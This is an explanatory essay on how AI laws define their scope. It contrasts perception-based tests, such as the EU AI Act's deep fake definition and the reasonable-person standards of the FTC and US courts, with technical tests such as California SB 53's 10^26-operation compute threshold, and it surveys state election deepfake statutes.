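# Human Perception and Technical Properties as Legal Definitions in AI Regulation

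## How an AI law decides what it covers

The definitions in an artificial intelligence law determine which systems, content and companies it covers. Legislators have written them in two main ways. Some definitions depend on human perception, such as whether a video would look real to a viewer or whether a user could take a chatbot for a person. Others depend on a technical fact, such as the amount of computing used to train a model or the use of AI to make an image. Both kinds appear in enacted law in the European Union and the United States. AI systems have improved a great deal since legislators drafted most of these texts, but the wording has mostly stayed the same.

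The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a "deep fake" partly by how people perceive it. Entry 60 in the Act's list of definitions, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya as *Article 3 Definitions*, covers image, audio or video content that AI generated or manipulated, that resembles existing people, places, objects or events, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025 and regulates the developers of the most advanced models, uses a technical property. It defines a "frontier model" as one whose training took "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations".

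Applying the European definition means judging what a viewer would believe, while applying the Californian one means adding up the computing that went into a model. A model that used enough computing is a frontier model even if it disappoints every user. The European definition also has a technical condition, that AI generated or manipulated the content, so a staged film with a lookalike actor falls outside it no matter how many people the film fools.

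### The technical terms

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model's outputs fit its data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is one calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in a standard computer format. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to reach 10^26 operations. Legislators took an interest in training compute because of "scaling laws", the finding that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, as Curl (2025) explains in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*.

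Researchers at Stanford coined "foundation model" in 2021 for a model that learns from broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. SB 53 borrows the idea, defining a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The Legislature did not define those phrases further. In *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook of legal definitions of AI, Adams, Bogen and colleagues expect disputes over them.

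A chatbot is a program that people converse with in text or speech, and most current ones run on a foundation model. A companion chatbot is built to sustain a social or emotional relationship with the user. The model and the product built around it are legally distinct. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 academic papers, selected from 896, and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents. It found that definitions were often ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly at the boundary between "model" and "system". It proposes that a model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, and that a system adds other components, including an interface. Under these definitions, GPT-4 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. SB 53 applies to models, so it may not cover the safety filters and routing software that shape what a ChatGPT user encounters,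 as Adams and colleagues point out.

Provenance is a property of content. It includes where an image or recording came from, how somebody made or edited it, and the record of this that travels with the file. The record may be metadata or a watermark, a signal the maker places in the content so that software can later identify its source. A screenshot, a crop or heavy compression can remove either one.

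### Scope, trigger, exemption and duty

The definition at the front of a statute is only one of several parts that determine whom it binds. This scope definition identifies a class of things or people. A trigger is the event that creates an obligation for a member of that class, and the duty is what that member must then do. An exemption excludes someone or something that would otherwise be covered.

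The full text of SB 53, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets out a scope, triggers, duties and exemptions. The terms "frontier model" and "frontier developer" set the scope. Deploying a new frontier model triggers a duty to publish a transparency report before or at deployment. Discovering a critical safety incident triggers a duty to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The exemptions are scattered through the law, and some are inside definitions. For example, a developer that gives a model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it has not "deployed" it, and so does not yet owe a transparency report.

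Even careful readers mix these parts up. Curl describes SB 53 as applying to companies with revenues above $500 million that train a frontier model. In the law's text, the revenue figure only separates "large frontier developers", who must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, from other frontier developers, who need not. A start-up with almost no revenue that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would still have to produce the transparency report and the incident reports.

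The EU's provisions on deepfakes are spread over several articles in the same way. Article 3 defines a deep fake but imposes no obligation. Article 50 places the duty to disclose on the "deployer", the person or body using the AI system. Article 3 excludes from the definition of deployer anyone who uses the system in "a personal non-professional activity". A convincing fake that somebody makes at home to amuse friends is therefore a deep fake under the Act, but its maker does not have to label it.

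Definitions also need to be more precise when they trigger heavier duties. A definition that covers some harmless videos does limited damage if the law only requires a label, but it would be much harder to defend in a criminal offence. Drafters can sometimes avoid defining AI at all. Adams and colleagues end their handbook by arguing for this approach. Discrimination, unsafe products and deceptive practices all predate AI, they argue, and a law against the conduct itself can apply without anyone having to decide whether the tool was AI.

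### Perception-based and technical definitions, and the cases between

A perception-based definition covers content or a system if a person would see, hear or believe something specified about it, for example that a video is authentic. Whether a technical definition applies depends on how someone made the system or its output, regardless of what anyone perceives. If a camera and an image generator produced images that matched pixel for pixel, viewers would get the same impression from both, and the only difference would be how each was made.

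Many conditions in real statutes are harder to classify. It helps to establish who makes the judgment, what they are judging, when, and from what evidence.

| Condition | Who judges | What they judge | When | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video "would falsely appear" authentic | The publisher, later a regulator or court | The impression on a viewer | At publication, and again in a dispute | The video, its setting, testimony, surveys |
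| More than 10^26 operations | The developer, later a regulator | Arithmetic used in training | Before training, from the plan; afterwards, from records | Hardware logs, cloud bills |
| Intent to deceive | A judge or jury | The speaker's state of mind | After the event | Messages, captions, what the speaker knew |
| Revenue above $500 million | The company, later a regulator | The size of the company and its affiliates | Once the calendar year has closed | Financial accounts |
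| Software "simulates human conversation" | The provider, later a regulator or court | What the product does, or how it strikes users | At launch and in use | Design documents, transcripts |
| A score above a set level on a capability test | Whoever runs the test | Performance under test conditions | After training | Test results |

Laws on election media often require intent to deceive. This requirement resembles a perception test because both concern deception, but it depends on the speaker's state of mind rather than the audience's perception. A clumsy fake that fools nobody can meet the requirement, while a flawless fake that its author posted as an obvious joke may not. Intent is therefore neither a perception-based nor a technical condition, even where drafters include it in the definition of the content. In practice, some evidence is relevant to both tests, since a court may infer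 intent to deceive from the effort someone put into making a clip look real.

A revenue floor describes a company rather than how a model was made. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the expert study that shaped SB 53, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) distinguish thresholds that measure the developer (staff, revenue), the cost of development (compute, money), the model (test results) and its impact (number of users). They warn against generic measures of the developer, which could miss DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that built an influential model, and cover a large firm in another industry that may only be trying AI out. A spending threshold can combine a measure of the firm's total spending with a measure of what it spent on one model. Michigan's House Bill 4668, as described in Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, would cover any entity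 that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model.

The phrase "simulates human conversation", common in chatbot laws, is ambiguous. It may describe a function, producing replies in the form of a conversation. That is a technical condition, and ELIZA, a simple pattern-matching program from 1966, meets it. The phrase may also describe an effect, the sense of talking with a person, in which case whether a program qualifies depends on its users. Comparing software to humans does not by itself settle which reading applies. The definition of AI that the US Congress adopted in a 2018 defence authorisation act includes systems that solve tasks requiring "human-like perception" and systems "designed to think or act like a human". That definition could cover a logistics program that the public never sees. Sun and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Krafft and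 colleagues which found that AI researchers define AI by technical function, while policymakers define it by likeness to human thinking and behaviour.

Capability-based definitions form a third category, alongside those based on human perception and those based on technical properties, and they are common enough to need their own name. They cover a system according to what it can do when tested. The EU's version changes as the field advances, because it defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Terminology varies. The August 2026 survey *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* sorts definitions by five mechanisms: a written description, a numeric threshold, the context of use, formal designation by an authority, and the type of output. It labels the numeric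 group "capability-based" and includes compute and parameter count in it. Yet parameter count measures only a model's size, and a large model can perform poorly.

### Yardsticks for a definition

Governments are still deciding what AI laws should cover. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) includes the question of which companies frontier AI policies should cover among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53, and notes that New York and Illinois have similar frameworks. A definition can succeed or fail on how well it fits the harm, how simple it is, whether a party can know in advance that the law covers it, whether an outsider can verify coverage, and whether that coverage drifts over time.

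Section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code directs the California Department of Technology to review SB 53's main definitions every year and make its first recommendations to the Legislature by 1 January 2027. Under subdivision (b), the department must consider to what extent people can tell, before they train or deploy a model, whether the law will cover them, "with an aim toward allowing earlier determinations if possible". It must also consider how complex the determination is, preferring simpler determinations, and aim for definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". These criteria follow three considerations in the report by Bommasani and colleagues, who called them determination time, measurability and external verifiability.

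The oldest of the five concerns is whether a definition fits the harm the law is meant to address. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) collected the requirements that EU and US law place on legal definitions. The first two are that a definition must not be over-inclusive, covering cases outside the law's purpose, or under-inclusive, missing cases within it. The rest are precision, understandability, practicability and flexibility.

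Both faults appear in the two definitions at the start of this section. The deepfake definition covers a holiday photograph from which someone has used AI to erase a stranger, because the image resembles a real place and would falsely appear authentic, though it does little harm. It may miss a sexual deepfake captioned as fake, which deceives nobody but may still humiliate the person it shows. For the compute definition, Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service and the law counted the compute used to train the original model, the holiday-rental company might qualify as a frontier developer. The compute definition could also miss a small "student" model trained to imitate a large "teacher", a technique called distillation, because the student may rival the teacher while using far less compute of its own.

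Legislators sometimes knowingly leave gaps in what a law covers. In SB 53's findings, they acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary. In other cases, legislators leave gaps because they misunderstand the people the law protects. *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions* (Boine, 2025) argues that the EU's ban on manipulative AI rests on flawed assumptions about human rationality and free will, and therefore leaves out a wide range of manipulative practices.

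Developers need to know early whether a law covers them because some duties make sense only early. A developer can estimate training compute while drawing up the budget, but test scores exist only after development, and the number of users is known only after release. Bommasani and colleagues note that a government can hardly demand good practice in handling training data from a developer who first learns after deployment that the law applies. Simplicity also depends partly on whether experts agree on how to measure a quantity. Where they disagree, enforcement may stall while the parties argue about method.

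Companies can less easily opt out of a law quietly when outsiders can check whom it covers. The same report cites earlier AI policy in New York, where regulated entities decided for themselves whether they were in scope and widespread "null compliance" followed. Definitions based on compute are only moderately easy for outsiders to verify. The firms that run data centres may be able to check a developer's total, but the public cannot, and Alibaba has not disclosed the figure for Qwen. Perception-based definitions have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Anyone can watch a published video and judge how real it looks, but the publisher cannot reliably know beforehand what a court will conclude. This is true even under a reasonable-person test, where the court considers what an ordinary, sensible viewer would think. The EU wording mentions only "a person". California has used almost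 the same phrase, "would falsely appear to be authentic or truthful", without mentioning any observer, according to a bill digest on LegiPlex.

Drift is a change in what a fixed text covers, caused by a change in technology or in people, and it can widen or narrow coverage. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute, so strong models can fall below a compute threshold, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that legislators may have to update such thresholds very often as a result. Cheaper hardware lets ordinary developers cross the same threshold. Perception tests cover more clips as generators improve, but may cover fewer as audiences grow more suspicious. General definitions of AI have drifted too. After ChatGPT appeared, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) revised its widely copied definition to make sure that it included generative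 models. The US Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill, defines its subject by the decisions a system affects, without specifying a technique, and Adams and colleagues report that this approach needed no update.

### Rules and standards

Long before AI, lawyers described part of this contrast as the difference between rules and standards. A rule fixes the content of the law in advance, while a standard leaves some of it to whoever decides the case. Louis Kaplow, a scholar of law and economics, gave the distinction its best-known economic treatment in a 1992 article, "Rules Versus Standards". In Kaplow's example, a ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. In both cases, somebody has to work out which speeds are too dangerous. Legislators do this once, in advance, if the law is a rule, whereas a standard leaves drivers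 to guess and a court to decide afterwards.

Rules are likely to take more work to write than standards, but less work to obey and enforce. Writing a rule is therefore worth the effort when the same situation comes up often, because one rule can settle thousands of cases, but wasteful when cases are rare. Rules are also easier to learn, so people are more likely to learn them and act on them.

SB 53's compute threshold is a rule, and the EU's test of appearance is a standard. On Kaplow's account, legislators seem to have matched them the wrong way round, since a standard would suit the few companies that train frontier models and have lawyers, and a rule would suit the many people who post synthetic images without legal advice. They probably did so partly because compute has a unit and realism does not, which left them no figure for realism to write into law. Certainty also matters more to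 a company about to spend a hundred million dollars on one training run than to someone posting a clip.

The distinction between perception-based and technical definitions overlaps with the distinction between rules and standards, but they are not the same. A legislature could write a perception-based rule, under which a clip counts as a deepfake if more than half of a survey panel takes it for real. Technical definitions can also be standards, such as SB 53's "broad data set", which sets no numerical threshold. California's provenance law, AB 853, requires large platforms to detect and label AI-generated content "to the extent technically feasible". Curl fears this qualifier could make the requirement ineffective, since a platform may argue that detection is no longer feasible once somebody has removed the provenance data.

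A standard can become more like a set of rules as courts apply it. Kaplow observed that where judges follow precedent, the first decision on a set of facts works as a rule for the next similar case. Videos vary so much that this could take a great many decisions. Applying a numeric rule does not refine it, and someone has to rewrite it when it goes out of date. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology, so changing the 10^26 figure will take a new statute. Congress also has less room to leave such details to an agency. The Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended the doctrine under which courts deferred to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, and Adams and colleagues conclude that Congress now has to get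 its definitions right in the legislative text.

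## Realism and deception judged by a reasonable person

Lawyers were judging how things strike an ordinary person long before AI, mostly in advertising cases. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business conduct, explained its test in a letter to Congress in October 1983. Under the FTC (1983) policy, an advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer "acting reasonably in the circumstances" on a point that would probably affect what that consumer buys or does. The agency adopted this test in its 1984 decision in *Cliffdale Associates*, according to a U.S. Department of Justice court filing.

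The 1983 wording set a higher standard for finding deception. Until then a "capacity to deceive" had been enough, according to the textbook chapter *Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission*, and one appeals court had held that the law protected the whole public, including "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous". Critics expected the new test to make deception harder to prove, and two FTC commissioners dissented from the letter.

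### How a court applies the test

Under a reasonable-person test, a judge, jury or agency considers how a hypothetical person of ordinary sense would have understood the item, so one gullible viewer's reaction does not settle the matter. The FTC quoted a 1963 decision that gave the example of Danish pastry. A few people may believe that all of it comes from Denmark, but an American baker who advertises "Danish pastry" is not legally deceiving anyone.

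A reasonable consumer need not be a typical one. Under the FTC's policy, an advertisement is deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers", and the agency set no percentage for that minority. The standard also depends on the audience. If a company markets a cure to terminally ill people, the FTC considers how an ordinary terminally ill person would understand the claim. It judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know.

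A court also has to decide how closely this viewer looks, since somebody scrolling past a clip notices less than somebody who pauses it to study the hands. The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall, or "net," impression and does not assume that people read everything. Accurate text may not correct a false headline because readers may only glance at the headline, and fine print often fails for the same reason. In one case the FTC cited, the company's own expert testified that a consumer would typically spend "a few seconds at most" on the advertisements in dispute.

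The FTC generally does not pursue puffery, which is obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, but context can make such exaggeration deceptive. A seller who described a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" argued that the phrase was puffery and lost, because the surrounding claims were so inflated that the phrase made them more believable. A disclaimer helps only if people would notice and understand it.

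If an advertisement makes a claim outright or plainly implies it, the FTC may be able to establish the claim from the advertisement alone. Otherwise it turns to surveys, expert opinion, consumer testimony and copy tests, in which researchers show people an advertisement and ask what they took it to mean. In a 1976 case, *Leonard Porter*, FTC staff alleged that unmarked souvenirs sold in Alaska led buyers to think that Alaska Natives had made them by hand. The commissioners dismissed the complaint because the staff had not shown what buyers assumed, and they would not infer it from the objects alone.

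That caution also applies to synthetic video. By the hearing, the judge knows that the clip is fake and may find its flaws obvious, so a survey of people who have not been told may be better evidence than the judge's own impression.

### Three tests that sound alike

A law can test whether an item looks real, whether it would mislead people, or whether it did mislead people. A realism test compares the item with an authentic one. A likely-deception test, such as the FTC's, covers the whole message, including the caption and the setting, and depends on whether a reasonable person would come away believing something false. An actual-deception test depends on whether the item misled actual viewers. The FTC does not have to prove actual deception, but a person who sues for fraud usually has to show that the lie deceived them.

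Suppose there are three clips of a mayor. The first is an AI cartoon in which the mayor rides a dragon over the town hall, dropping tax bills. The second is a lifelike AI video, posted by a well-known satire account, in which the mayor solemnly announces that residents may now pay their taxes in cheese. The third is real, unedited footage of the mayor leaving by a back door during a fire drill, captioned "Mayor flees tonight's budget vote".

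| Clip | Realism | Likely deception | Actual deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon cartoon | Fails: nobody would take it for footage | Fails | Probably fails, though a small child might believe it |
| Cheese video | Meets the test | Probably fails on the satire account; may meet the test once someone reposts it without the account's name | Depends on what actual viewers believed |
| Fire-drill footage with false caption | Looks authentic because it is | Meets the test | Met if anyone believed the caption; fails if nobody watched |

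A law that used only the realism test would cover the cheese video wherever it appeared, but not the false caption. A likely-deception test would do nearly the opposite. The result of an actual-deception test depends partly on luck, since the test would miss an expert forgery that reached only five sceptics but cover a clumsy one that fooled a single viewer.

The reposted cheese video also raises a question about responsibility, because the satirist made a joke and somebody else made it deceptive by removing the context. A law that applies to the video itself makes it hard to distinguish between them. Congress faced this problem in the 1990s, in a much darker setting.

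### From "appears to be" to "indistinguishable"

The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 extended the federal ban on child pornography beyond images of real children. One provision covered any image that "is, or appears to be," of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, which is a realism test. Another covered material advertised or presented in a way that "conveys the impression" that it showed a minor engaging in such conduct, which is closer to a likely-deception test. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down both provisions as overbroad because they prohibited a substantial amount of speech that the First Amendment protects.

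The Court had allowed bans on child pornography in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) because producing it involves abusing children. In *Ashcroft* it stressed that *Ferber* rested on how the material was made, not on what it communicated. A ban based on appearance went further, covering adult actors who looked young and computer-generated images made without any child. The government argued that the law had to prohibit both real and generated images because they were becoming hard to tell apart. The Court replied that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech.

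The presentation provision failed for a different reason. As the Court later explained in *United States v. Williams* (2008), a person could have been prosecuted under it for possessing unobjectionable material that someone else had promoted as child pornography. In the mayor's case, this would be like punishing a viewer for a stranger's caption on the fire-drill footage the viewer had saved.

In its reply brief in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the U.S. Department of Justice argued for a narrower reading of the Act, under which it reached only images "virtually indistinguishable" from photographs of actual minors and so did not prohibit drawings, paintings, sculptures or cartoons. O'Connor (2002), who dissented in part, accepted that reading. The challengers had objected that even "virtually indistinguishable" raises the question "from whose perspective?" O'Connor thought the problem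 exaggerated, because the Court had never required "mathematical certainty" of a statute. Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Scalia would also have upheld the ban on computer-generated images, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Supreme Court strikes down portions of virtual child porn law*, but six justices voted against it.

Congress took up the dissenters' phrase in the PROTECT Act of 2003. The U.S. Code now defines "indistinguishable" as virtually indistinguishable, such that "an ordinary person viewing the depiction would conclude" that it shows an actual minor engaged in the conduct. The definition excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. Specifying the viewer and what the viewer must conclude largely answers the question about perspective, but it does not answer the majority's main objection, since a computer-generated image made without any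 child has no victim in its production, however real it looks. Justice Souter, dissenting in *Williams*, wrote that people had reasonably read *Ashcroft* to require proof of real children before the government could punish a transaction in such pictures.

The 2003 Act also replaced the presentation provision with an offence that applies to the person who presents the material. The government must prove that the defendant believed, or intended someone else to believe, that the material either was obscene and showed a minor or showed an actual minor. The Court upheld this offence in *Williams* by seven votes to two. Because liability depends only on the defendant's own words and beliefs, the law no longer covers a person who innocently holds material that someone else mislabelled.

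### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress applied a realism test to sexual deepfakes in the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The act defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate visual depiction of an identifiable individual, created through software, AI or other technological means, that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". The technical part of the definition excludes little, since it covers a face pasted onto a body with an ordinary photo editor as well as an image made with the latest image generator.

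The realism condition does the most to narrow the definition, but it fits the harm imperfectly. A crude but recognisable fake can humiliate the person it shows, yet it falls outside the definition because a reasonable person could tell it from a photograph. A caption underneath reading "made with AI" does not make the picture itself easier to tell from a photograph, so a captioned forgery probably still qualifies. Text printed across the image might change that, because the viewer must consider the depiction "as a whole". The definition does, however, require an identifiable individual, so there is a real person whom the image can injure, which was not true of the computer-generated images in *Ashcroft*.

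The Act's criminal provisions apply to people who "knowingly publish" such images in certain circumstances, according to the Congressional Research Service. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, says these provisions took effect as soon as the Act became law. Platforms have a separate duty, which the FTC enforces, to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. On 20 May 2026, Newsroom America reported that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites, urging them to comply. In September, the FTC told people whose requests had gone unanswered for 48 hours to report the platform at a dedicated government site (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

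These steps concern whether platforms remove images on time, so they do not test what a reasonable person would find indistinguishable. Victims may not be able to bring the test cases themselves because the Act gives them no express right to sue, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*. A 2022 federal law lets people sue over genuine intimate images, but whether it covers digital forgeries is unsettled. For now, the meaning of the phrase depends largely on which cases prosecutors and the FTC choose to bring.

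### The EU definition, clause by clause

The AI Act's definition of a deep fake is wider in almost every respect. The duty to label deep fakes took effect on 2 August 2026. Two weeks earlier, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explained how the Commission reads each part of the definition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

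The content must be image, audio or video that AI generated or manipulated. A similar provision in the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, does not include the technical condition that AI was used. It lists the marking of realistic fakes among the measures that very large platforms may take against systemic risks.

The content must also resemble its subject. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, adds that the resemblance should be "appreciable". The Commission takes this to mean a high level of similarity, which the deployer judges by comparing the content with its subject. The two need not be identical.

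The subject of a deep fake must be "existing". The Commission takes this to include anyone or anything that "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed", so a lifelike video of a person who was never born can be a deep fake. It reasons that realistic inventions can deceive people too, and an invented eyewitness may indeed do as much damage as an imitation of a real one. But most readers would probably take an existing person to be somebody who is or was alive, so a court might not accept this generous reading. The Commission excludes fantasy, such as a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower or mice arguing about cheese.

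The list of subjects, "persons, objects, places, entities or events", leaves out very little. "Entities" covers animals, and "objects" includes consumer goods, so an AI image that makes a product look better than it really does can be a deep fake.

Finally, a deep fake must be content that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The Commission takes "authentic" to mean that the content is what it purports to be in its source or making, and "truthful" to mean that its message is correct. Because falsely appearing to be either is enough, content can be a deep fake without containing a false statement. The Commission gives the example of a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff on the past year's results. The results may be accurate, but the chief executive never gave the speech.

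#### Whose perception "a person" means

Under Article 50(1) of the same law, chatbot providers need not tell users that they are dealing with AI if this is obvious to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" (quoted in Orrick's *EU AI Act*, 2026). The definition of a deep fake in Article 3(60) refers only to "a person". The Commission concludes from this difference that deployers should consider everyone who might foreseeably see a deep fake, including children, elderly people and others who know little about AI, rather than an average viewer. Fooling that part of the audience may be enough to make the content a deep fake.

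This moves much of the way back to the position the FTC abandoned in 1983. The FTC also adjusts its reasonable-consumer standard for vulnerable groups, but mainly when a seller targets or particularly affects them. Under the European guidelines, it can be enough that these groups are in the foreseeable audience. But the Commission does not expect a deployer who shows a video only to subscribers, or in a company newsletter, to plan for the general public or anticipate strangers spreading the video further.

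Under the guidelines, context matters but intention does not. If viewers do not expect authenticity, the content might not falsely appear authentic to them. AI-made background scenery in a feature film is therefore unlikely to meet the definition, while a digitally de-aged actor probably does. Minor edits, such as removing a passer-by from a photograph, also usually fall outside the definition, although its wording alone seems to cover that example.

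The three clips of the mayor are classified differently here than under any single test. The dragon cartoon is not a deep fake. The fire-drill footage is not one either, because no AI was involved, so the most misleading of the three clips needs no label. The cheese video probably is a deep fake, even on the satire account. The Commission's example of satire, an AI-altered image that puts a real politician in a scene clearly meant to mock a policy, still requires disclosure, though in a form that does not spoil the work. This lighter requirement applies only to works that are "evidently" satirical, artistic or fictional, which calls for another judgment about the audience. If viewers might be unsure, the work needs the ordinary label.

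Businesses had hoped for a narrower interpretation of "deepfake". The law firm Reed Smith notes in *Always read the label* that the Commission kept the breadth of its earlier drafts, and that the legal concept is considerably wider than everyday usage, in which the word suggests impersonation or malice. Much of that breadth comes from how the Commission reads "existing" and "a person", and the Court of Justice could narrow either reading without any change to the Act.

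### The case for perception tests and the case against

The main argument for perception tests is that they test for what causes the harm. A fake recording of a bank manager is dangerous because it sounds like the bank manager, and it is equally dangerous whether the criminal used a voice-cloning model or a talented mimic. Perception tests also do not need rewriting for each new technique. The FTC's 1983 policy mentions neither websites nor algorithms, but the agency has since applied it, in its *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements*, to advertisements whose format hides that they are advertisements. The argument is weaker where the harm is not deception, as with crude sexual images. It also does not support the EU's additional requirement that AI be involved.

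The oldest objection is vagueness. Under the US Constitution, a criminal law is void for vagueness if it fails to give a person of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it prohibits, or has so little content that it invites discriminatory enforcement. Opponents argue that "appears authentic" is vague because people see things differently. The best reply is in *Williams*, where the Court reasoned that almost any statute produces close cases, and that the requirement of proof beyond a reasonable doubt deals with them. A law is vague when nobody can say what fact the prosecution has to prove, as with statutes that punished "annoying" or "indecent" conduct.

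By that measure, the definition in the PROTECT Act looks safe, because whether an ordinary person would conclude that a picture shows a real child is a definite question, even when the answer is uncertain. But *Williams* concerned what a defendant believed or intended, which is a fact about an actual person, whereas an imaginary viewer's reaction is hypothetical. The Court did add, however, that juries routinely decide whether someone's words fairly convey a false representation, which is much the same exercise. The objection is stronger against wording that leaves the viewer undefined, as in the EU's "a person", or that mentions no viewer, as in the similar Californian phrase. In the EU, the Commission has had to specify the audience through non-binding guidance.

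A law can also be clear enough for a court and still discourage lawful speech. The films that the justices discussed in *Ashcroft* included *Romeo and Juliet*, *Traffic* and *American Beauty*, and anyone possessing three such films could have faced prison with no defence. People who make photorealistic satire have a similar but smaller worry, because a more skilful imitation comes closer to the legal definition. Drafters can reduce this deterrent effect by requiring that the speaker knew the content was false, exempting parody, or imposing only a light duty such as a label. But a label can ruin a joke, and US judges have had to weigh that drawback in challenges to election laws.

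Speakers also want to know before they publish whether the law covers their content. A large advertiser can run a copy test, but someone posting a clip from a phone cannot, and the European guidelines leave deployers to assess resemblance and context case by case. Past decisions help a little, as Kaplow's account of precedent would suggest. The easiest way for deployers to protect themselves from the European uncertainty is to label anything doubtful, but this may fill feeds with labels that people learn to ignore.

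How much this uncertainty matters depends on how much worthwhile speech lies near the line. O'Connor made this point in *Ashcroft*. The Court had named valuable films that used only adult actors, and O'Connor agreed that the ban went too far there, but wrote that the challengers had given no example of a wholly computer-generated work that fell within the ban and was valuable or harmless. By the same reasoning, uncertainty does less harm under the TAKE IT DOWN Act than it would under a general law on realistic fakes. Someone unsure whether a sexual image of another person is realistic enough to be a crime can avoid the risk by not publishing it without consent, and the public loses very little. A satirist unsure about a video of a mayor could avoid the risk only by withholding the satire.

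## Election deepfake laws and their record in court

Satirists have brought most of the major lawsuits against American election deepfake laws, and several of those suits arose from one video. On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then vice president and a presidential candidate. In it, an AI copy of Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". The video drew more than 100 million views, according to the *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026) by Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the non-profit law firm that represents Kohls. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video. In September he signed two bills against deceptive election media, and Kohls sued minutes later.

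By the end of 2025, more than two dozen states had passed laws on deceptive AI or manipulated media in elections. Federal judges have ruled in challenges to the laws of California, Hawaii and Minnesota, and only one plaintiff's case depended mainly on whether a video would look real to a reasonable person.

### The definitions compared

Texas passed the first election deepfake law in 2019. Section 255.004 of its Election Code makes it a crime to create a "deep fake video" and have it published within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The law defines this as a video made with "intent to deceive" that "appears to depict a real person" doing something that never happened. The definition doesn't refer to a reasonable person. It also doesn't mention AI, so a video spliced by hand could qualify.

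Minnesota's section 609.771, from 2023, combines a realism test with a technical condition. The production must depend substantially on "technical means" and not on someone's skill at impersonation, so the law doesn't cover human mimics. California passed three laws in 2024. AB 2839 restricted what people could distribute, AB 2655 required large platforms to act on posts that users reported, and AB 2355 requires political committees to label advertisements made with AI. Hawaii's Act 191, also from 2024, has the longest list of techniques.

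| Law | Perception | Technique | State of mind | Duty and period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas 255.004 | "appears to depict a real person" | None | "intent to deceive"; intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | Ban, 30 days before an election |
| Minnesota 609.771 | "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it | "technical means" | Knows or should know it is a deep fake; intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | Ban, 90 days before an election; extended in 2024 |
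| California AB 2839 | "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record" | "digitally created or modified" | Knowing distribution, with malice | Ban with a label exception for satire, from 120 days before an election |
| California AB 2655 | Much the same as AB 2839 | Digitally created or modified | Nothing about the poster's intent | Platforms remove or label reported posts close to an election |
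| California AB 2355 | Looks authentic, or changes what a reasonable person would understand | "generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence" | None | Label on committees' advertisements |
| Hawaii Act 191 | "Would cause a reasonable viewer or listener to believe" it | AI, listed machine-learning techniques, or "digital technology" | Reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing votes | Ban unless labelled, February to the general election in even years |

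The technical conditions exclude less ordinary footage than they seem to. Under AB 2839, a trimmed phone video counts as "digitally created or modified", so the law relies almost entirely on its reasonable-person test to separate deepfakes from ordinary footage. Minnesota's condition is narrower but still covers media made with conventional editing software.

Bans usually apply for one to four months before a vote. Most states with bans let speakers avoid liability by adding a label, although Texas and Minnesota do not. Hawaii required the label to stay on screen for the whole video, in letters at least as large as any other text, and required the maker of an edited clip to cite the original recording.

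### California: platform immunity, then free speech

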